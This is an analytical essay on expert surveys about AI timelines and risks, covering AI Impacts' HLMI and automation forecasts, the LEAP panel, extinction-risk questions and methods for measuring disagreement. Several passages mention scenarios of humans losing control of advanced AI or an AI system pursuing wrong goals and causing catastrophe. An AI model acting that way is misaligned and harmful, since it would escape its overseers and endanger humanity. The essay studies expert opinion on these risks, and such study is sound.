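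The forecast date for full automation of labour has been more erratic. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier, even though the two events are very similar. Some of that may be noise, because the early rounds were small and only a minority of respondents were asked about occupations. From 2022 to 2023 the date moved 48 years earlier, a change too large to be noise, judging by the test that Grace and colleagues ran on answers from respondents who were asked to name years.

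The 2023 round has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 round only because more people answered. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion, but it does not make the forecast more certain. Individual respondents still disagreed by many decades. Of those who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, about one in seven put it within 7 years and about one in seven put it at least 50 years away.

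Researchers' answers about what would follow HLMI have changed much less than their predictions of when it will arrive. AI Impacts asked them about an argument, close to Christiano's, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. The typical respondent therefore doubts that progress would speed up as fast as Christiano expects, but does not dismiss the idea.

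### Every task, or every occupation

In all four rounds, researchers have put full automation of labour more than fifty years after HLMI. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or very soon after it.

The gap is just as clear in the raw answers that Adamczewski reports, so the curve-fitting did not create it. In 2023, the median number of years until a 50% chance was 20 for HLMI and 70 for full automation. People asked instead for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

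The two questions went to different participants, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, so no individual researcher gave contradictory answers. Someone who saw both questions might well notice the conflict and change an answer. But because participants were divided at random, those who gave early dates for tasks would probably, on average, have given late ones for occupations if asked.

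Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but point out differences between the questions that could have contributed to it. For example, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without a major disruption. People asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse.

Adamczewski's version of the results shows how much disruption that would take. In it, the average probability of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the average probability of HLMI is a little over 50%. If the two events are really the same and disruption explains the whole difference, the chance of full automation by 2051 must be at least 50% times the chance of no disruption. Since that product can't exceed 20%, the chance of no disruption can be at most 40%. Researchers would have to think that science will more likely than not suffer a major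 breakdown by the middle of the century. Some may think so, but it is hard to believe that the average respondent does.

The questions about particular jobs are a more promising explanation. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work and tried to name the occupation that will be hardest to automate is primed to think of obstacles. Someone who goes straight to the phrase "every task" may picture what AI already does and imagine it done better. This would explain the gap without assuming that anyone was careless. It would also mean that briefly thinking about concrete cases can shift a researcher's forecast by decades, and the survey can't show whether this improved the forecast. Naming the hardest occupation might have corrected an overly optimistic first impression or given one difficult case too much weight.

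Respondents may also have understood "task" more narrowly than the definition allows. They may have thought of writing a report or reading an X-ray, but not of running a hospital ward for a year, which should also count under the definition. If many people read the question this way, their HLMI date is for machines that outdo people at separate pieces of work, and the date for machines that could replace whole workforces is considerably later. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely than those for full automation, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

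AI Impacts also collected indirect evidence on timing by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median area will reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, so it seems to favour the HLMI date, but only weakly, because the calculation leaves out two things. Machines would match people at everything only when the slowest area had caught up, which would take longer than 19 years. The calculation also ignores any acceleration, which would shorten the time, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

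### Naming a year, or naming a probability

In 2023, the forecast from researchers who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the forecast from those who named probabilities reached it after 34. The question format should make no difference, because a researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long a 50% chance will take, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years.

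The next table compares the median answers of people who gave probabilities with the curve of the researcher in the worked example, who gave the median years.

| Years from 2023 | Median probability of HLMI, from people who gave probabilities | Probability implied by the median answers of people who gave years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 82% |

The same wording effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, including for subjects much more familiar than HLMI. Adamczewski's example is the retail salesperson. Half of those asked for a probability for 2043 said 50% or more. If the wording made no difference, about half of those asked for the year of a 50% chance should have named 2043 or earlier, but about 85% did.

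Part of the explanation may be that the forms let people express different things. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can write 0% beside every year. If she must instead say when the chance will reach 90%, she has to answer as if it will, and she can show her doubt only by naming a very remote year or leaving the box empty. Some people did name remote years, but someone with milder doubts may write a large round number such as 100. People may also take the numbers on the form as a hint. When they see 10, 20 and 40 years, they may assume that this is the reasonable range and spread moderate probabilities across it.

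Both mechanisms are unrelated to AI and would probably affect doctors or bankers answering about their own fields. The doubling is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers are especially ignorant about AI. It is much better evidence that most of them had no date in mind when they opened the survey and made one up in response to the questions, which fits Alexander's point that many had never thought about human-level AI in these terms.

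The 2023 round gives a date of 2040 or 2057, depending on the form of the question. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and no evidence yet shows which form produces more accurate long-run forecasts.

The wording matters less for comparisons between rounds. AI Impacts used both forms every time, so the form can't explain the change from 2060 to 2047. Even the 34 years from people who gave probabilities in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. The survey is therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates than of the dates researchers expect.

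### The people who did not reply

Five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Portfolio reports that in 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 replies remained.

Grace argues that these response rates are normal. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Another recent survey of AI researchers, of similar size, had a 4% response rate. These comparisons are a fair answer to the criticism that AI Impacts' rates were unusually low, but they don't show that the people who replied are typical, since a survey with a normal response rate can still be badly biased.

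Better evidence comes from 2023, when AI Impacts collected details about a large number of the people who hadn't replied and compared them with those who had. Most groups had responded at similar rates. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have shifted the averages much. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. In each of the first three rounds, they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with a first degree from North America did, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

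Hardly anyone gave up partway through, whether from dislike of the questions or for another reason. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Each question has far fewer answers than the survey had respondents because of the random division, not because respondents were skipping questions, as many critics had assumed.

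These checks work only for traits that AI Impacts could look up, such as gender and place of study. They can't show whether, among people of the same gender and background, those who find the future of AI exciting were more willing to spend fifteen minutes on the survey. Such people might well expect machines to match people sooner. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Even if all of them were safety researchers, they could not have moved the median far.

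The more serious gap in the 2024 round may be staff at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that a separate panel of experts expected much slower progress than the heads of those companies do. If the staff agree with the heads, the published dates are later than a survey of the whole profession would give, though not necessarily less accurate.

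### Whether the method of analysis changes the dates

Adamczewski also examined the choices made in turning raw answers into a published curve, and found a flaw in the fitting. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but not always the third. The median fit was acceptable, but some were poor, matching two answers well and missing the 10% or 90% answer by a wide margin. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the probability above 99.9%.

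This happens because the fitting penalises squared gaps between probabilities, so, like the Brier score, it handles probabilities near 0 or 100% poorly. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three answers. These curves represent individual respondents more faithfully but barely change the group's dates.

The way the curves are combined matters much more. Grace and colleagues take the mean of the respondents' probabilities, which in Adamczewski's reconstruction does not reach 80% for full automation of labour until 2843, a date few respondents are likely to have had in mind. The mean rises so slowly because a minority gives full automation almost no chance at any date. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents split into two large clusters, one that thinks full automation almost certain by then and one that thinks it almost impossible, so the mean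 falls between them, where few respondents' estimates lie.

Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead, and combines the questions on tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and only moderate confidence in combining the questions. The combined curve prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them, but 2073 is a compromise between conflicting answers, and nobody has explained why they conflict. If respondents misunderstood one of the questions, the date from the other question is better than the combined one.

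His more useful proposal is to always report at least two points on the curve, and preferably the range of opinion too. A single year hides how much respondents disagree. On his analysis, a quarter of them think automation by 2048 has less than a 1% chance, and another quarter think it has more than a 60% chance.

### A panel that answers again and again

AI Impacts draws a new sample for every round, so it can't track how individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's first report, describes monthly surveys about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. The members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also asks superforecasters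 and members of the public the same questions, and it analyses the reasons people give as well as their forecasts.

The survey's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the survey's demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile of that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

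Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's medians imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%, because the 50% has to be multiplied by the 80% from the first step. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

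Researchers dispute what would count as human-level AI, but if the question asks when the panel will agree, a vote of named people will settle whether the forecast came true. The forecast then depends partly on how quickly the panel accepts that a system qualifies. If a qualifying system appeared in 2045 and half the members took five years to accept it, the correct answer would be 2050.

An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described events. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of the panel is not a probability.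 Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the rest will choose "moderate" might think there is almost no chance that rapid progress is the right description. The objection was correct, and the institute changed its wording, according to a comment on its own post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree.

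The panel's date is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts date. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. LEAP's experts, who had seen more than a year of further progress, expected AGI later than that. Yet HLMI looks harder to achieve and so should come after AGI. It covers physical work as well as office work, and it requires machines to be cheaper than people, while AGI on LEAP's definition can cost five times as much as people.

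The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than AI researchers do, and requiring a majority verdict may add some years. The wording may also matter, because LEAP's definition, like the full automation question, makes people consider occupations one by one. AI Impacts has found in every round that asking about occupations produces much later dates than asking about tasks. Nobody has yet given the same people both definitions, which would show how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

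Looser definitions produce much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is far too small to compare with the larger surveys, and its respondents may not be typical of the field. Someone in that 22.3% could also accept LEAP's forecast, because a system can match a well-trained person at many intellectual tasks and still fall short of the best professionals in most occupations.

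## How experts are asked whether AI will do good or harm

Survey teams ask AI experts about benefit and harm as well as dates, because a researcher who expects machines to match people by 2042 may look forward to it or dread it. Some teams ask for probabilities, others ask for a single verdict, and one invited people to write down what worried them. Newspapers tend to print the results side by side, although 10% in one survey can mean something different from 10% in another.

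### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

AI Impacts asks every respondent one question about good and harm. Respondents are told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and are asked how good or bad this will be for humanity in the long run. They answer by dividing 100% among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The survey's examples of the two extremes are rapid growth in human flourishing and human extinction.

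Suppose a researcher gives these outcomes probabilities of 25%, 40%, 15%, 13% and 7%. She thinks a good outcome is more than three times as likely as a bad one (65% against 20%), so she counts as an optimist. She also sees a 7% chance of something as bad as extinction. If she could choose only one outcome, her answer would leave out one of these opinions.

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the 2,704 people who answered the question in 2023 thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts concludes in its summary that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together.

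Optimists made up 68% of respondents, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These worried optimists were about a third of all respondents. Overall, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance, so more than half of the people with this worry were optimists, and researchers can't be sorted cleanly into an optimistic camp and a worried one.

The answers don't show how much a respondent cares about each outcome. The researcher in the example might think extinction would be so bad that a 7% chance of it outweighs the chance of flourishing. The 68% think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but some of them may still think that building HLMI isn't worth the risk.

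The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in the first survey, in 2016, to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. When Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, the medians were 20% for extremely good and 2% for extremely bad.

By this measure, researchers became slightly less worried between 2022 and 2023, even though they had come to expect HLMI much sooner. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

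### Asking about extinction directly

AI Impacts also asks each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The cause is future AI advances in the general version and people's inability to control advanced AI in the second. The third adds a 100-year deadline to the general version. The table gives the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues.

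| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control produced the highest answers, and in 2022 its median was also twice that of the general version. Its answers should have been no higher than those to the general version, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster. People could also use obedient machines against each other, as Bengio fears. The difference between 47 and 51% is small enough to be partly chance. If it is real, the likely reason is that naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine, much as picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation harder to imagine.

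Portfolio reports the 2024 results from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The general version had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median for the general version doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3%. A small shift in opinion was enough to double the median because respondents prefer round numbers, and few choose anything between 5 and 10%. Across the three versions, about 47% of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, so the median was 5%. In 2024 that share rose by about four percentage points, to more than half, and the median became 10%.

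Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% may still find that alarming. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10% and called that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common such views are.

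### Whether the wording inflates the fear

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already believe in the danger. He objected especially to questions that tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

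The assumption can't explain much of the result, because the extinction questions don't include it and the answers to them were similar. In 2023, the median was 5% for the five-outcome question, which does include the assumption, and 5% or 10% for the extinction questions.

A comparison within the survey gives the critics better support. In 2023 the same pool of people gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% in the general extinction question. Extinction is an extremely bad outcome, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the second, though some respondents may have considered disempowerment bad but not extremely bad. But respondents saw the good outcomes only in the first question, where they divided 100% among five outcomes. Asking directly about extinction probably does raise the highest answers, even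 though the typical respondent said 5% both times.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Describing the mechanism more fully would make the answers easier to interpret, but it might not lower them, since the version of the question that names a cause got the highest answers.

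Other critics suspect that worried people were more willing to respond, or that AI Impacts is biased toward alarm because of its funding. Some of its funders support the effective altruism movement, which has campaigned about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of what it raised for the survey goes to respondents. In 2022 it sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including those of groups known for worrying about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

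The 2023 survey's best evidence against self-selection bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. People with little interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the general question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different, and the event took place more than two years after the 2023 survey, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap.

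But if people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as the rest, careful thought can't have produced most of the 5% answers. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and AI Impacts tells readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Katja Grace defends a narrower use of them. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which, if true, would be a good reason for the public to relax. The survey shows that the claim is false.

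### What people mean by 5%

A respondent who writes 5% might only mean that the danger is small, and the answer can depend heavily on the form of the question. Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 risk tournament, gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those from the usual question.

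AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. It argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or far more, which can hardly be a tiny number rounded up. If reflection corrected the error, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given much lower answers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. AI Impacts also knows of no replication of the effect.

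The argument about whole numbers is the weakest of these, because a person may choose 5% as a polite way to say "unlikely" without rounding. The argument about researchers who had thought more is stronger. The lower answers may also be inaccurate, since an example about lightning could pull estimates down just as a percentage format pulls them up. But if AI researchers are as easily swayed, the survey can no longer show that they take extinction seriously. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of its next sample to answer in odds.

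### Different disasters with similar numbers

AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It included disempowerment to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. Some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction, and AI Impacts thinks extinction's share of the probability may be low. Respondents may also think of different causes for extinction and disempowerment.

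People tend to drop the distinction between extinction and disempowerment when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it." He left out disempowerment and added a condition that isn't in the question. Asking about the two outcomes separately would solve the first problem.

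Other surveys have defined the bad outcome differently. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about catastrophic harm in the next five years. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

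| Survey | Disaster | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths, or losses above $100 billion | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | 2050 | From low to 60–80% |
| Michael and colleagues | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% called it plausible |

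The MIT and AI Impacts surveys both produced a figure of 10%, but an event that cost $110 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the MIT survey and fall far short of counting in the AI Impacts survey. The 36% is a share of people, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance may or may not call it plausible.

The highest risk estimates Svenska Dagbladet received came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Some other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with this last group, whose members cannot be counted in a survey that accepts only a number.

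Questions about harm would be clearer if they set a threshold that anyone could check, such as a number of deaths, because people may disagree about whether humanity has lost control of its future. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

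### Asking for one overall verdict

Most surveys use the simpler question of whether AI's effect will be positive or negative. Portfolio reports that in the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

The LEAP panel answered a similar question in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over twenty years, which is close to Pew's figure. But 42% of the panel's public members expected the same, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. It isn't clear why, but LEAP's public members have agreed to answer regular surveys about AI, so they may be unusually interested in it. Differences in the answer options could also matter. Pew's 39-point gap between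 experts and the public therefore can't be assumed to hold across surveys.

The table includes three other surveys with a similar question. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of computer science professors, and Playtech reports the October 2026 Cybernews poll.

| Survey | Experts | What they judged | Leaning positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% |
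| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | 68% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Panel of experts | Effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% |
| Pew, 2025 | AI experts in the United States | Effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Long-run effect on humanity | 48.5% |

The figures are lower in the more recent surveys, but this doesn't establish a trend because the questions and samples differ. Optimists outnumber pessimists in every survey for which both figures are known. In the Cybernews poll, for example, 29.1% expected a negative effect.

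Asking for one overall verdict hides how much probability each researcher gives to good and bad outcomes, which the five-outcome question records. In the Cybernews poll, 9.7% of the researchers chose the worst answer, an extremely negative effect on humanity. The similar figure in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes, is an average of the probabilities that all the researchers gave. If every researcher had given extremely bad outcomes a 9% probability and good outcomes most of the rest, nobody would have chosen the worst answer in a poll that allowed only one.

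LEAP's experts also judged particular effects, and their answers show that an overall rating of "positive" can leave out harms that most experts expect. While 72.7% said AI will make people better at solving problems, 68.4% said it will make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The public agreed with the experts about relationships, but only 36.9% of the public expected AI to help people make difficult decisions, compared with 58.3% of experts.

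### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and published the results in 2025. They asked an open question about concerns, so respondents had to think of their own answers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) as their main concern.

This result doesn't prove that the 10% median from AI Impacts is a product of leading questions, because the 3% is a share of people and the 10% is a probability. The same group of researchers could produce both numbers. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment and is almost certain to spread false information. If three of them name extinction as their main concern and the other 97 name false information, then 3% will put existential risk first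 when asked an open question, and their median answer to a probability question will be 10%.

AI Impacts found this pattern among its own respondents. The researchers who produced the 10% median worried more often about everyday harms than about a powerful AI system going wrong. AI Impacts asked them how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, and 77% about the manipulation of public opinion. The figures were 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals or causes a catastrophe.

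Yet the 3% is informative, because if researchers ranked their concerns by multiplying each harm's probability by its severity, a 10% chance of everyone dying should come first for nearly all of them. Either they rank concerns some other way or they don't quite believe their own 10% estimate.

One survey result from 2023 suggests that experts may give more weight to problems they can usefully work on now. AI Impacts summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who read the summary, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem harder than others in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Someone with these views could easily leave out extinction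 when answering an open-ended question about current concerns.

The samples also have flaws. AI Impacts points out that O'Donovan and colleagues got few replies and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts' own sample leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Many people who publish there study discrimination and other present harms, so including them would probably make everyday concerns even more prominent.

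### Measuring the size of the change

LEAP panelists also forecast how AI will compare with past technologies by 2040. They divide their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9 and the rise of humans is at Level 10.

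In spring 2026 the average expert gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9, 11% to Level 10 and the remaining 30% to everything below electricity. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Since the summer of 2025, the mean level forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Because the institute compared the same 264 people, a change in who replied can't explain the rise. Most of them hardly changed their forecasts, but 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

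This scale measures how much experts expect AI to change the world, whether for better or worse. A researcher who expects AI to end disease and one who expects it to end humanity could both put all their probability on Level 10. The rise in expectations is therefore not evidence that experts have become more hopeful.

LEAP gets closer to measuring benefits with questions about specific achievements. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. These forecasts can eventually be checked against actual sales, which is a great advantage over asking whether AI will be good for humanity. But sales are only a rough guide to benefit, because a drug's sales count in full even if chemists would soon have found an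 equally good drug without AI.

### Asking how fast AI should advance

AI Impacts asks respondents which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In 2024, Portfolio reports, 34% chose slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress, and the share choosing much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. Nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

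Respondents answer on the assumption that any change in speed affects all projects equally. This removes one of the main practical objections to slowing down, which is that a rival company or country would race ahead. Someone who chooses "slower" may still oppose a slowdown by her own company or country alone, so the 34% can't be read as support for any particular policy.

Knowing a researcher's estimate of the danger doesn't tell us how fast she wants AI to progress. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 34% wanted slower progress. So at least a third of the 51% preferred the current speed or a faster one, or had no preference. They may think that the benefits justify the risk, or that better safety work would reduce it more than delay would. Respondents agreed much more about safety work, with 72% wanting society to give research on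 reducing AI's risks a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

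## How disagreement is calculated from the answers

The average answer to a survey question doesn't show how much experts disagree. Suppose a survey team asks 100 researchers how likely AI is to turn out well for humanity, and the average answer is 50%. All 100 may have said 50%, in which case they agree that the outcome is uncertain. Or 50 may be certain that AI will turn out well and the other 50 certain that it will turn out badly, in which case half of them are wrong. A government advised by the first group has to plan for an outcome that nobody can foresee, while a government advised by the second should find out what each side thinks the other has missed.

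### Separating doubt from disagreement

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, separates each researcher's own doubt from the disagreement between researchers. A good outcome scores +1 and a bad one −1. If a researcher gives a good outcome the probability *p*, her expected score, or mean, is 2*p* − 1. Her variance, the average squared distance between the score and that mean, is 1 − (2*p* − 1)². If she says 50%, her mean is 0 and her variance is 1, the highest possible. If she is certain, her mean is +1 or −1 and her variance is 0.

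Now pick a researcher at random and draw an outcome using her probabilities. Over many such draws, the scores have this variance:

total variance = average of the personal variances + variance of the personal means

The average of the personal variances measures within-person uncertainty, which is how unsure researchers are of their own answers. The variance of the personal means measures between-person disagreement. In the table, the researchers in panel A are unsure of their own answers, those in panel B disagree with each other, and those in panel C also disagree, but less than those in panel B.

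| Panel | Chance of a good outcome | Average answer | Within-person uncertainty | Between-person disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone says 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Half say 100%, half say 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Half say 80%, half say 20% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

Panel C would look badly split in a newspaper, but nearly two thirds of its variance is the researchers' own doubt. The total is 1 in every case because it depends only on the average answer, so separating doubt from disagreement requires the individual answers.

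Published percentiles put limits on how much of the total variance comes from disagreement. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within 40 years. Adamczewski reports a mean answer of 54.6%, with 15% of people at or below 10% and another 15% at or above 95%. If HLMI's arrival within 40 years counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the total variance is 0.546 × 0.454, or about 0.25. The people in these two groups alone contribute at least 0.054 to the variance between people, so disagreement makes up at least a fifth of the total. The same percentiles, with the median of 50%, limit it to at most about three quarters. Adamczewski has released the survey data with his code, so anyone can calculate the exact figure.

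Some apparent disagreement comes from how questions are worded. Suppose that researchers would all answer 60% to one wording of a question and 30% to another. If a survey team gives each wording to half of them and combines the results, about 9% of the total variance will look like disagreement, even though everyone who saw the same wording gave the same answer. Adamczewski acknowledges that his own charts have this problem, and that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. He combines the wordings anyway because he thinks a useful summary requires it. That is defensible for a headline date, but a team that wants to measure disagreement should measure it within each wording.

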